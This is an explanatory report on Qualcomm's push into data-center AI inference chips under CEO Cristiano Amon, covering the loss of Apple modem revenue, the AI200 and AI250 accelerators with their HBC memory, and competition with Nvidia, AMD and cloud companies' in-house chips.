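# Qualcomm's data-center AI strategy under Cristiano Amon and its place in the competition for AI computing power

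## Why Qualcomm is looking beyond smartphones

Qualcomm is an American semiconductor company based in San Diego and the largest independent designer of smartphone chips by revenue. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, dates its incorporation in California to 1985. The company's Snapdragon processors run many of the more expensive Android phones, and its modems have connected most recent iPhones to the mobile network. Apple is now replacing those modems with its own, and Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, wants to make up the loss in other markets, above all by selling chips to the data centers that run artificial intelligence.

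Qualcomm earns its money through two divisions. QCT designs chips and sells them to makers of phones, cars and other equipment. Contract manufacturers known as foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, make its processors and modems, so QCT competes with other chip designers for factory space. QTL licenses Qualcomm's patents on cellular technology to phone makers, which pay a royalty on their devices. Licensing is a much smaller business than chips but has much higher profit margins. In the quarter to June 2026, pre-tax profit was 69% of revenue in licensing and 26% in chips, according to LSEG's transcript, *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

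The figures below come from *高通第四季度营收同比下降8%，汽车业务营收增89%首破20亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on Qualcomm's November 2026 results. Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 ended on 27 September 2026, and its "Internet of Things" category includes tablets, networking gear and industrial machines.

| Business | Fiscal 2026 revenue | Change on year | Last quarter | Change on year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
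| Handset chips | $24.1 billion | −13% | $5.14 billion | −26% |
| Internet of Things chips | $7.1 billion | +8% | $1.89 billion | +4% |
| Automotive chips | $6.0 billion | +52% | $1.99 billion | +89% |
| Patent licensing | $5.6 billion | flat | $1.30 billion | −7% |
| Whole company | $43.1 billion | −3% | $10.32 billion | −8% |

Amon is an engineer who first joined Qualcomm in 1995, rose to run the chip division and became chief executive on 30 June 2021. The policy most associated with him is diversification, which means selling technology Qualcomm developed for phones for use in cars, PCs, factories and headsets, so that the company depends less on phone sales. Cars are the clearest success so far, and data centers are the newest and largest addition.

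Training builds an AI model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It does new arithmetic for each token it produces, so inference costs rise with use. An AI accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic, and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. Amon is mostly pitching Qualcomm for inference, where he thinks its experience working within the limits of a phone battery is useful.

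### The end of the iPhone modem business

A modem turns data into radio signals and back. It has to find a cell tower, stay connected as the phone moves between towers, and handle the many frequency bands and network generations that carriers around the world still use, without draining the battery. Few companies have managed to build a good one. In most Android phones with a Snapdragon, the modem is part of the main processor. Apple designs its own processors and bought Qualcomm's modem as a separate part, so it needed only one successful modem design of its own to replace Qualcomm's chips.

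Apple had reasons to want its own modems. It and Qualcomm sued each other around the world for two years over royalties and modem supply. They settled in April 2019, with a payment from Apple, a patent licence and a multiyear agreement to buy chips (Apple, 2019). Later that year Apple bought most of Intel's smartphone-modem business. Developing a modem took longer than Apple needed it to, and in September 2023 Qualcomm announced that it would supply modems for the iPhone launches of 2024, 2025 and 2026 (Qualcomm, 2023). Apple put its first in-house modem, the C1, into a cheaper iPhone in February 2025.

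Qualcomm had told investors to expect a gradual exit from the iPhone, with its modems in about 20% of the models launched in autumn 2026. On the July 2026 call, its finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, said the share would be "materially lower" because of supply constraints. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked whether Qualcomm was in effect starving Apple to send the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala rejected that description, saying that supply was part of the reason and that the lower share was where discussions had ended up. His answer left unclear how much of the cut was Qualcomm's own choice.

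Palkhiwala forecast that revenue from chips sold to Apple would fall by about 50% between the September and December 2026 quarters. The December quarter used to be Qualcomm's best because of new iPhone sales, but he told analysts to stop expecting that pattern. For fiscal 2027, he expected less revenue from Apple than the "little over $2 billion" in his earlier guidance.

### What Apple still pays

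Apple's use of its own modems does not end the royalties, because iPhones with those modems still connect to networks whose standards draw on Qualcomm's patents. The patent licence is also a separate contract from the chip supply deal. When the companies extended the supply deal in 2023, Qualcomm said in a presentation quoted by Thurrott that the licence "remains unchanged".

Apple's 2019 patent licence from Qualcomm ran for six years, with an option for Apple to add two more. In January 2024 Qualcomm said that Apple had exercised the option, extending the licence to March 2027, according to a statement quoted in iClarified's *Apple Extends Agreement to Use Qualcomm Modems for Two More Years* (2024). The extension covered the patent licence, despite the word "modems" in the headline. BNN Bloomberg's *Qualcomm secures extension to global patent licensing pact with Apple* (2026), a Reuters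 report, describes the option as still open, which seems to be a mistake. On 24 September 2026 Qualcomm announced a renewal that takes effect on 1 April 2027, immediately after the extended licence ends.

Neither Apple nor Qualcomm has disclosed the length or price of their licence renewal. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Patent-Lizenzabkommen zwischen Apple und Qualcomm verlängert*, cites 2019 estimates of $8 to $9 per device. At that rate, every 100 million iPhones would bring Qualcomm $800 million to $900 million, most of it profit, though the new terms may differ. 凤凰网 reported that Qualcomm also renewed long-term licences with Huawei and the phone maker Transsion. Licensing revenue was flat in a bad year for phones, and it gives Amon steady cash while the chip business changes.

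### How the AI boom hurt phone sales

Apple accounts for only part of the 26% drop in handset revenue. The rest of the phone business faces a shortage of memory chips, caused by the same data-center construction that Qualcomm hopes to profit from. AI accelerators need a lot of memory, and data-center operators have been willing to pay for it. Because memory makers have limited production capacity, the price of phone memory has risen steeply. On the July call, Amon cited "unprecedented memory prices" and shortages across the supply chain caused by data-center demand.

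Phone makers have responded in several ways, nearly all bad for Qualcomm. Wheatley (2026) reported in *The chips are down* that they have raised prices, which reduces demand. Some have also protected their margins by using a cheaper Qualcomm chip in a premium phone, or last year's chip instead of the new one. In China they ran down stocks before ordering more. Palkhiwala expected the handset market to shrink by a low-teens percentage, with the cheapest phones worst affected. He estimated the damage to Qualcomm at 20% of its Android chip revenue and more than $1.50 of earnings per share. That is a large sum for a company that earned $10.54 a share in fiscal 2026, excluding one-off and certain other items.

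Qualcomm's own costs are also rising, including those for wafers, packaging and testing, and it has begun passing them on through price increases that Palkhiwala described as "double digit". Amon did not think the increases would reduce sales much, since they are small next to what phone makers now pay for memory. That is plausible, but it also means Qualcomm can do little to fix the problem, because a discount on its chip would not lower the price of the phone much either.

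Amon said in July that sales to Chinese phone makers had hit bottom in the June quarter. The September-quarter figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Handset revenue held at about $5.1 billion, roughly in line with Palkhiwala's forecast of growing Android sales and falling Apple sales, but the published figure does not separate the two. Qualcomm forecast chip revenue of $9.0 billion to $9.6 billion for the December quarter, compared with the $9.0 billion it had just reported.

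### The arithmetic of replacing Apple

Qualcomm has promised that revenue from everything other than handsets will grow by more than 60% in fiscal 2027, enough to replace all the revenue from Apple products in fiscal 2026. Qualcomm does not routinely publish the Apple figure, so Rasgon worked it out from this promise on the July call. Growth of 60% would add about $7.5 billion, so Apple must have been worth about that much. Palkhiwala called this "a fair range of estimate" and pointed to the company's slides for more precise data. The figure is therefore reasonable, but it should not be used as an independent check on the plan it was derived from. If it is right, Apple supplied about 31% of Qualcomm's handset chip revenue in fiscal 2026 and 17% of its total revenue.

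Automotive and Internet of Things revenue was $13.1 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Qualcomm's full-year results. Growth of 60% would add $7.9 billion, for a total of about $21 billion in fiscal 2027.

Data centers have to supply most of the increase. Qualcomm is targeting data-center revenue of $0.3 billion in fiscal 2026, $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and more than $15 billion in fiscal 2029. The $4.7 billion rise in fiscal 2027 is three-fifths of the growth Qualcomm has promised for that year. The other $3.2 billion looks attainable. Automotive revenue in the September quarter was running at an annual rate of $8 billion, $2 billion above the total for the year, so cars would supply well over half of that $3.2 billion if revenue stayed at the same rate.

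The base figure for data centers is a little uncertain. Wheatley put the segment's revenue at $650 million in the September quarter, more than double the target for the full year. Qualcomm doesn't report data-center revenue separately, so this claim can't be checked directly. Its three published chip lines add up exactly to the division's total, so any data-center revenue is included in one of them. Wheatley also reported that Qualcomm's revenue rose 8% in a quarter when it fell, so the lower data-center figure seems safer to use.

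If the data-center business reaches only half its target in fiscal 2027, non-handset revenue would grow by about 41%, or $5.4 billion. Qualcomm loses at least about $5.5 billion in Apple revenue that year, since a little under $2 billion may remain. The growth would therefore nearly replace the lost Apple sales, but it would not offset the weakness in Android. Replacing the lost profit is harder, because the first data-center revenue comes mostly from custom chips with much lower margins than Qualcomm is used to.

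Some evidence supports the 2027 target. Palkhiwala said in July that Qualcomm had purchase orders from two hyperscalers for custom chips, that wafers were already in production and that revenue would begin in the December quarter. Qualcomm repeated the $5 billion figure in November, when Amon told analysts, "We don't have a demand issue; it's a supply issue." Purchase orders are much firmer than a forecast, but with two customers, a delay at either one could reduce 2027 revenue.

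In November 2024 Qualcomm was aiming for $22 billion of non-handset revenue by fiscal 2029. In June 2026 it raised that target to $40 billion, with more than $24 billion to come from cars and the Internet of Things and more than $15 billion from data centers, a market the 2024 target left out. Non-handset revenue would have to grow about 45% a year to rise from $13.1 billion to $40 billion in three years. Palkhiwala expected non-handset products to make up about two-thirds of chip revenue by then, which implies roughly $20 billion from handsets, less than in fiscal 2026. The plan can therefore succeed without a recovery in phones, but it relies on products that customers have yet to test. Amon acknowledged in July that many customers wanted to see working silicon before deciding on Qualcomm's new accelerator and server processor.

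### An earlier attempt at servers

Qualcomm has tried to enter the data center before. In November 2017 it launched the Centriq 2400, a general-purpose server processor with up to 48 cores built on the Arm architecture, which phone chips also use. Qualcomm argued then, much as it does now, that phone-style engineering would do the same work with less electricity. But Intel held nearly the whole server market, and most server software had been written and tuned for Intel's architecture, so the electricity savings had to be large enough for buyers to justify the work of switching.

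Broadcom, a rival chip company, made a hostile bid for Qualcomm in the month Centriq launched. While fighting off the bid, Qualcomm's management promised shareholders $1 billion in cost cuts. The server group was an obvious target because it spent heavily and brought in little revenue. Qualcomm cut the group's staff during 2018 and gave up on Centriq as a commercial product. Amon was running the chip division when Centriq launched and became the company's president in January 2018, so he was a senior executive during both the launch and the withdrawal. Centriq's failure is weak evidence about the technology, which was not on the market long enough to be judged, but better evidence of how Qualcomm treats a costly new business when shareholders grow impatient.

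In April 2019 Qualcomm announced a narrower product, the Cloud AI 100, an accelerator for inference only. It used AI processing technology from Qualcomm's phone chips, and customers could add it without replacing the main processors in their servers. The current data-center line grew out of it. In July, Amon scheduled connectivity chips for fiscal 2026 and custom chips and new accelerators for fiscal 2027. A server processor, the kind of product Qualcomm abandoned in 2018, is due in fiscal 2028.

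## Amon's case for efficient inference, from phones to data centers

Amon thinks Qualcomm can succeed in data centers this time because the work done there is changing. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model again and again, use far more tokens than chatbots, so he expects inference to become the main job of AI hardware. Electricity and memory limit how many tokens a data center can produce, and Qualcomm has had to conserve both in phones for decades. If Amon is right, the established suppliers' lead in hardware built for training matters less, and a newcomer with a better inference chip still has a chance. He said "It is never too late for Qualcomm" at the company's investor day in New York on 24 June, dismissing the worry that the market was already too crowded (Qualcomm, 2026).

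### How much inference agents will need

Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data-center business, told the same audience that one request to an agent sets off 50 to 100 calls to a model and can generate over a million tokens. That is plausible for a long task, since an agent searches, drafts, checks its work and tries again, calling the model at each step. Amon cited a projection, without naming its source, that the world's annual demand for tokens will grow 40-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.5-fold a year.

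Hardware needs grow more slowly than token demand, because each generation of chips produces more tokens per chip. Qualcomm, for example, promises 54 times as much memory bandwidth per card by 2028. If token output per card rose by the same factor, the world could meet a 40-fold rise in demand with fewer cards than it has now. Amon therefore needs token demand to grow faster than chip efficiency. The chip and memory shortages of 2026 suggest that it is doing so now, but they are weak evidence about 2030.

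Amon has been predicting a shift from training to inference since at least November 2025, when Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon* reported his view that AI would come down to generating tokens with the least power. But he doesn't need inference to overtake training to meet Qualcomm's fiscal 2029 target for all its data-center products, which is about 2% of the $680 billion market that Pialis said was open to the company's new memory design.

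### Why decode waits for memory

A language model answers a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each parameter from memory and applies it to every token of the prompt, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token, and it does only a couple of operations with each parameter. Its arithmetic units are idle most of the time, so memory bandwidth usually determines the speed.

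Pialis overstated the problem by saying that models grow 240-fold every two years while memory only doubles. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. At that rate, models would have reached 42 trillion parameters by 2022, yet a full rack of Qualcomm's current accelerator, the AI200, can run models of at most 10 trillion, according to its specifications. The memory limit still exists, because it comes from the way decode works and not from this growth rate.

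Qualcomm announced the AI200 and its successor, the AI250, in October 2025. Each AI200 card has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold a very large model. The card uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, which costs less per gigabyte than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in most leading accelerators. The 56 cards in a rack have a combined bandwidth of 414 terabytes a second (TB/s), or 7.4 TB/s each.

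The AI250 introduces High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). In a conventional accelerator, stacks of HBM sit beside the processor, and data cross thousands of tiny wires between them. HBC puts a small processor directly under a stack of LPDDR and connects the two vertically, as Carvajal (2026) explains in *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference*. The small processor handles operations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic, and data travel to the main chip only when necessary.

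In a press release for the investor day, Qualcomm (2026) gave the AI250 a design target of 133 TB/s of "effective" bandwidth per card, 18 times the AI200's figure. The target for the AI300, which uses a second generation of HBC, is 54 times the AI200's figure. The main chip does not receive data at 133 TB/s, so the gain applies only to work that the processor under the memory can do.

A card can decode no faster than its bandwidth divided by the data it reads for each token. The table is for a model that reads 100 GB per token, such as one that uses 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

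| Card | Bandwidth per card | Ceiling for one user | Qualcomm's schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI200 | 7.4 TB/s | 74 tokens a second | On sale in 2026 |
| AI250 | 133 TB/s | 1,330 tokens a second | Samples in first half of 2027 |
| AI300 | About 400 TB/s | About 4,000 tokens a second | Samples in 2028 |

### Sharing a card between users

Data centers usually process many users' requests together on one card, so the card fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. With 18 users, an AI200 could therefore produce 1,330 tokens a second in total, as many as an AI250 serving one user. The AI250 can also serve many users at once, but as their number grows, its arithmetic units eventually become the limit. Suppose both cards can do enough arithmetic for 5,000 tokens a second, a number invented for illustration.

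| Users served together | AI200 total | AI250 total | AI250's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 1,330 | 18 times |
| 18 | 1,330 | 5,000 | 3.8 times |
| 68 | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| 68, each with 5 GB of history | 1,140 | 5,000 | 4.4 times |

The last row accounts for the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for each conversation. The card has to read each user's cache separately, so users can't share those reads, and the cache grows as the conversation gets longer. Agents build up long histories, which favors HBC. They also take many steps in sequence, so some customers will pay extra for fast responses, which operators can only provide by putting fewer users on each card. HBC should therefore be most useful for fast or long-running agents and least useful for short chats served in bulk.

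The ceiling of 1,330 tokens a second also assumes that the whole model fits in HBC memory. Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* lists 38.6 TB of memory for an AI250 rack, or about 690 GB per card if the rack holds 56. It does not specify how much of that is HBC, which matters a great deal to buyers because a small amount of slow memory can cancel most of the benefit. If all of it is HBC, a 100 GB model fits easily. If a tenth of the model had to sit in separate memory as slow as the AI200's, and the card read the two parts one after the other, the ceiling would fall to about 490.

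Operators can also run prefill on one kind of hardware and decode on another. In a TWIML AI interview, *Qualcomm's AI250 Attacks the AI Inference Memory Bottleneck*, Qualcomm executive Durga Malladi said that cloud companies could use the AI250 for decode alongside their own chips. Qualcomm could then sell to these companies without replacing their existing systems, although the key-value cache would have to move between the two machines.

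### What electricity adds to the cost of a token

A system's total cost of ownership (TCO) is everything it costs over its life, including purchase, electricity, cooling and operation. TCO per token is that total divided by all the tokens the system produces. Qualcomm presents raising tokens per watt as the main way to lower that figure, and Pialis told investors that the metric "replaces FLOPS", the usual measure of arithmetic speed.

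Electricity is a smaller part of the cost than this suggests. A card that draws 1 kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $700 at $0.08 each. If buying and running the card costs $30,000 over five years before electricity, the electricity adds $3,500, so halving the card's power saves about 5% of the total. An AI200 rack is rated at 140 kilowatts, or 2.5 kilowatts for each card and its share of the other equipment, and halving that would save about 11%. By comparison, a card that produced twice as many tokens for the same price and power would halve the cost per token.

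Tokens per watt matters far more where a site can't get more electricity. A data center with 100 megawatts for its accelerators can run 100,000 cards at 1 kilowatt each. If equally fast cards use half the power, it can run 200,000 and sell twice as many tokens. The owner still has to pay for the extra cards, but doesn't have to wait for a new grid connection or power plant. So Amon's argument about power is strong for sites that have reached their power limit, but fairly weak for those with cheap electricity to spare.

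Elsewhere, the purchase price is likely to be the deciding factor. LPDDR has been cheaper than HBM, and HBC doesn't need the expensive slab of silicon that connects HBM to a processor. But the phone-memory shortage affects LPDDR, and one AI200 card needs as much of it as 64 phones with 12 GB each. Amon said in June that Qualcomm had secured the memory for its fiscal 2027 forecast, but he did not say at what price. Since Qualcomm does not list prices for the cards either, outsiders can't yet calculate their TCO per token.

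### Does phone engineering carry over?

Qualcomm's accelerators use the Hexagon NPU, a low-power AI processor from its phone chips. A chip that draws little power can still use a lot of energy per token if it takes longer to produce each one. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compared the same models on Apple's M4 Max, a laptop chip with low-power memory, and on data-center accelerators. Nvidia's B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per unit of energy as the Apple chip, and SambaNova's SN40L delivered 6.5 to 7.4 times as much. The result is for Apple's chip, not Qualcomm's, but it is evidence against assuming that mobile designs are generally more efficient.

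The older Cloud AI 100 gives more direct evidence. In the April 2023 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies submit their own results for review, it handled about twice as many image-classification queries per watt as Nvidia's H100. It also led in object detection, but the H100 led in language processing, which is closer to the work Qualcomm now sells its data-center chips for.

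In *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters*, Sada, Tatineni and colleagues (2025) tested a later version, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, on 15 open language models with 117 million to 90 billion parameters. They sent each system 32 to 256 requests at a time and divided its tokens per second by its power draw, as reported by the manufacturer's software. For each model, they compared Qualcomm's card with the fastest GPU setup they tried, usually a single Nvidia A100 or H200.

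Qualcomm's card produced more tokens per watt on 12 of the 15 models. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached 37 tokens a second per watt, compared with 17 for the A100. It did worse on Granite-20B and on both 70-billion-parameter models, including Llama 3.3 70B, where it reached 13 and the H200 reached 17.

These results probably overstate how well Qualcomm's card compares with the GPUs. The fastest GPU setup was not always the most efficient. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the fastest was a group of eight Nvidia A6000s drawing 1,242 watts, though a single A100 produced 83% as many tokens. Something other than the GPUs also seems to have slowed the tests, because the H200 ran GPT-2 more slowly than a model 600 times its size. Qualcomm's engineers supplied hardware and helped with debugging, so its card may have been better tuned than the GPUs.

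Some of the card's reported results are hard to reconcile with its memory bandwidth. Sada and colleagues reported 4,528 tokens a second from one card on Llama 3.3 70B. Even with the parameters compressed to half a byte each, the card's bandwidth of 548 GB a second would allow only about 16 passes through the model per second, or roughly 4,000 tokens a second in total for 256 users. The study is reasonable evidence that the card saved power on small models in that setup. It is much weaker evidence about large models and no evidence of how HBC will perform.

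Qualcomm's manufacturing experience may be more useful than its NPU. Amon said that Qualcomm buys over a million wafers a year made with the most advanced processes, and can raise production on a new process to 100,000 wafers within about two quarters, because phone launches require it. Few companies entering the accelerator market have done that. But HBC has a processor bonded under a stack of memory, which phone chips do not have, and Qualcomm still has to learn to make that part in volume.

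### Phones and data centers together

Amon describes Qualcomm's product range as a "compute continuum", from devices that use less than 2 milliwatts to racks that use about 200 kilowatts. He expects hybrid inference to spread across it, with easy steps of a task running on a phone or PC and harder ones in a data center. At the investor day he showed two computers doing the same job, researching a subject and building a web page. One sent everything to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the cloud, while the other also used models stored on the machine. Amon said the benefit ranged from 10% to 50% depending on the prompt and that the outcome was the same, though he gave no measure of quality.

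The same memory limit applies to phones. For example, a phone that can read 80 GB a second could produce at most 20 tokens a second with a small model that occupies 4 GB. At that speed, the million-token task that Pialis described would take about 14 hours, so phones can handle only small parts of such work for now. Qualcomm is developing a version of HBC as a co-processor for phones, which could raise this limit. But larger models also need more memory, and phone makers are struggling to afford what they already use.

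Running a task on a device instead of in the cloud reduces demand for data centers, but Amon argues that on-device AI and data-center demand will both grow. His projection supports this. If total demand rose 40-fold and devices went from producing almost no tokens to producing half of them, data centers would still have to produce 20 times as many as before. He also said that AI companies want to move work onto devices because they have better uses for their cloud capacity. That is a good reason while capacity is scarce, but if data centers were half empty, the same companies would have a strong reason to keep the work there.

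Qualcomm sells to both markets, so it has some protection if work moves from one to the other. That protection is limited because the company earns more from on-device AI only if people buy new or more expensive devices. Palkhiwala has been cautious on this point. In June he forecast that Android chip revenue would grow by about 5% a year, excluding any boost from agents. But in July, when an analyst asked about 2027, he predicted a smaller phone market and spoke of restoring Android growth once conditions stabilize.

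### Whether the new chips will arrive in time

So far, Qualcomm's comparisons between HBC and rival designs are its own estimates. The company claims up to eight times as many tokens per watt as GPU systems, but a footnote limits the claim to decode on "select models". The figure of six times more bandwidth per watt than HBM comes from published specifications. Qualcomm also promises four to eight times better "performance-per-watt" for the AI300, but its press release defines this as memory bandwidth per watt, not tokens per watt.

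Amon reported in July that Qualcomm had sent the finished design for the first generation of HBC to be manufactured. On 2 November the company announced that the first chips had passed validation in its San Diego labs, as Leong (2026) reported in *Qualcomm Validates HBC Silicon With Huge 18x Leap In AI Memory Bandwidth*. The chips read and wrote data through the whole memory path and did calculations next to the memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Qualcomm's HBC Silicon Passes the Lab. Volume Is the Real Test* (2026). These results show that the basic design works, but not how fast a finished card would run a language model.

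Qualcomm now plans to send AI250 samples to customers in the first half of 2027, according to *Qualcomm validates HBC memory architecture, targets AI250 samples in 1H27* (Liang, 2026). In June it said mid-2027, so the schedule is holding.

Counterpoint Research lists manufacturing yield, heat, programmability and immature software as the main risks of HBC. Yield is a concern because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of four layers were good 95% of the time, only 81% of stacks would work. Heat is a problem because memory loses data faster when hot, and HBC puts a processor directly beneath it. Jon Peddie Research considers HBC a credible way into the market but says Qualcomm will depend on memory makers' cooperation.

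Amon says it is never too late because the market moves fast enough to leave room for better technology. That speed also helps competitors, which will have newer products by the time the AI250 ships in volume. He pointed out that Qualcomm had brought forward its first data-center revenue from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2026. But that early revenue comes mostly from custom chips and from connectivity chips that Qualcomm gained by acquiring Alphawave, so it doesn't show whether he is right about inference. Customers will begin to test his argument when they run their own models on the AI250.

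## How Qualcomm compares with Nvidia, AMD and cloud companies' own chips

Sceptics have four main objections to Qualcomm's plan. Nvidia already dominates the market, customers have yet to test HBC, developers have built their programs around Nvidia's software, and Qualcomm's first data-center revenue comes mostly from low-margin work.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). At that rate, its data-center business takes in $5 billion, Qualcomm's data-center revenue target for fiscal 2027, in a little over four days. Qualcomm expects more than $650 million in data-center revenue in the December quarter (Prior, *Qualcomm's (NASDAQ: QCOM) Chip Margins Crater*, 2026). It would then need about $1.45 billion in each of the next three quarters to reach its target. The $650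 million is probably the figure Wheatley gave as September-quarter revenue.

Moor Insights & Strategy's *Qualcomm’s Datacenter Debut Is a Bet on Inference Economics* argues that Qualcomm isn't too late, because it already has large customers, and that the open question is when it will deliver. Qualcomm also doesn't need to overtake Nvidia to meet Palkhiwala's target of more than 5% of a $1 trillion market in five to seven years. But that share would be worth over $50 billion a year, more than twice the $22 billion in data-center revenue that Creative Strategies' *Qualcomm’s Second Platform Moment* projects for fiscal 2029 in its most optimistic scenario.

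Analysts have also questioned the technology. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) captioned the company's performance roadmap "Big numbers, vague specs", while Creative Strategies called HBC "interesting, needing further proof". In response, Qualcomm points to its working test silicon and the samples due in the first half of 2027. But Converge Digest reported at the October 2025 launch that the AI250 would be available in early 2027. Samples come before volume sales, so the AI250 seems to have slipped by at least a few months.

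At the investor day, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen asked about software, which he said had held back other companies. Louis Miscioscia of Daiwa compared Nvidia's position to that of Windows. Amon answered that if Nvidia were the only option for inference, it would be "the only thing shipping", and pointed to Google's chips as evidence that it isn't.

Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon called Qualcomm's "margin outlook" "lousy" in November, after the chip division's pre-tax margin fell from 29% to 24% in a year, as Prior reported. Most of that fall probably had little to do with data centers, since manufacturing costs had risen and the custom chips were not yet bringing in revenue. Palkhiwala expects gross margin to return to 48% to 50% by the March quarter.

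### Comparing chips from the same year

Qualcomm measures the AI300's efficiency against "existing" GPU systems, but a buyer in 2027 or 2028 will compare it with the systems on sale then. The table uses Qualcomm's specifications and figures that the other makers announced in 2025 and 2026. The dates come from the makers' own schedules, and a dash marks a power figure too uncertain to compare. SRAM is very fast memory built into the processor, where it takes up a lot of space.

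| Product | Purpose | Memory | Bandwidth | Power | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium3 | Training and inference | 144 GB HBM | 4.9 TB/s | — | December 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | Inference | 216 GB HBM | 7 TB/s | 0.75 kW | January 2026 |
| Google TPU 8i | Inference | 288 GB HBM | 8.6 TB/s | — | 2026 |
| AMD MI455X | Training and inference | 432 GB HBM | 19.6 TB/s | — | Second half of 2026 |
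| Nvidia Rubin | Training and inference | 288 GB HBM | 22 TB/s | About 2 kW (press reports) | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | Decode | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 TB/s | — | Second half of 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | Inference | 768 GB LPDDR | 7.4 TB/s | 2.5 kW (share of rack) | 2026 |
| Qualcomm AI250 | Inference | About 690 GB, HBC share undisclosed | 133 TB/s "effective" | — | Samples in first half of 2027 |
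| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | Training and inference | 1,000 GB HBM | 32 TB/s | 4.2 kW (share of rack) | Second half of 2027 |

The AI200 has the most memory of the 2026 products but only a third of Rubin's bandwidth. Its bandwidth per watt is also low. An AI200 rack moves 414 TB/s and draws 140 kilowatts, while a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs moves about 1,580 TB/s. Nvidia's rack would have to draw more than 500 kilowatts to have a ratio as low as the AI200's, and it draws far less. The AI200 is therefore best suited to customers who need to hold very large models, or many models at once, and care less about speed. A low price could make it attractive to others.

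The AI250 looks much stronger. Its bandwidth target is six times Rubin's and four times Rubin Ultra's, although that bandwidth will not apply to all of the card's work. Qualcomm's claim of six times HBM's bandwidth per watt may be out of date, depending on which chip it used for comparison. Nvidia's B300, from the generation before Rubin, moves 8 TB/s at up to 1.4 kilowatts. Rubin nearly doubles that efficiency if it draws about 2 kilowatts, so a sixfold lead over the B300 would be a little over threefold against Rubin. That would still be a large advantage if the finished card achieved it. The AI300 will face tougher competition, because Nvidia has scheduled another generation, Feynman, for 2028.

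Qualcomm's accelerators are also less flexible than GPUs. Amon is not aiming them at training, according to MarketBeat's *Qualcomm CEO Sees Handset Bottom, “Multiple Billions” in Data Center Revenue Ahead*. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* describes this as a deliberate trade-off that doesn't limit Qualcomm in its target market. The lack of flexibility could still deter a buyer who is unsure what models will look like in four years, since a GPU that falls behind at one job can often do another.

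### Nvidia's inference-only chips

Nvidia no longer relies on one kind of chip. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designed inference chips, and hired its founder. A Groq chip keeps the model's parameters in SRAM, which makes decode very fast, but each chip holds only half a gigabyte, so a 100 GB model needs at least 200 of them. Nvidia puts 256 in a rack and pairs them with Rubin GPUs, which handle prefill and the parts of decode that need more memory.

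This is the disaggregated inference that Amon describes as the future of the industry, and Nvidia scheduled its version for 2026. Pialis argues that HBC can serve both ends of the market with one product because it has bandwidth comparable to SRAM and far more capacity. In theory, this is HBC's clearest advantage. A single AI250 card could hold a model that would otherwise need most of a Groq rack, if enough of the card's memory is HBC. But TechRadar notes that the market is full of similar approaches to near-memory computing, so competitors may soon use the same idea.

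Google, Amazon and Microsoft can install their own chips in their data centers and adapt their software to them without persuading an outside customer to switch, so the chips don't need the best specifications in the table to be worth using.

### What CUDA does

AI chips run small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's CUDA, released in 2007, provides tools for writing kernels for its GPUs and libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned. Most AI developers use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them, so they rarely write CUDA themselves.

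Moving a model to another chip can be harder than it looks, because a kernel the model needs may be missing or slow. Engineers then have to write a replacement and arrange its data to suit the new chip's memory. They also have to learn new debugging tools and check that the model still gives good answers, since small differences in rounding can add up. New model designs often need new kernels, so some of this work recurs.

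The effort of adapting software to a different chip is easier to justify for inference than for training. A company serving one model to millions of people can spend months tuning it for a cheaper chip and recover the cost, while researchers change their training code constantly. Google's success supports Amon's argument that CUDA matters less for inference, but Google has spent years building its own compilers, the programs that translate a model into instructions for a chip. Smaller customers can't do that, so they depend on the chip supplier. Amon said Qualcomm can get new models running on its accelerator within 24 hours, which is useful, though they may still run slowly.

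### What Modular is meant to change

Qualcomm announced in June 2026 that it was buying Modular, a software company founded by Chris Lattner and Tim Davis, and completed the purchase in July. Modular's Mojo is a programming language for writing kernels that run on different companies' chips. Its MAX software loads a model and answers requests with it, and Modular Cloud spreads those requests across a data center. According to Counterpoint Research, Qualcomm claims the software lets its hardware match the inference performance of Nvidia's CUDA. Davis claimed Modular runs inference up to 50% faster on other companies' hardware.

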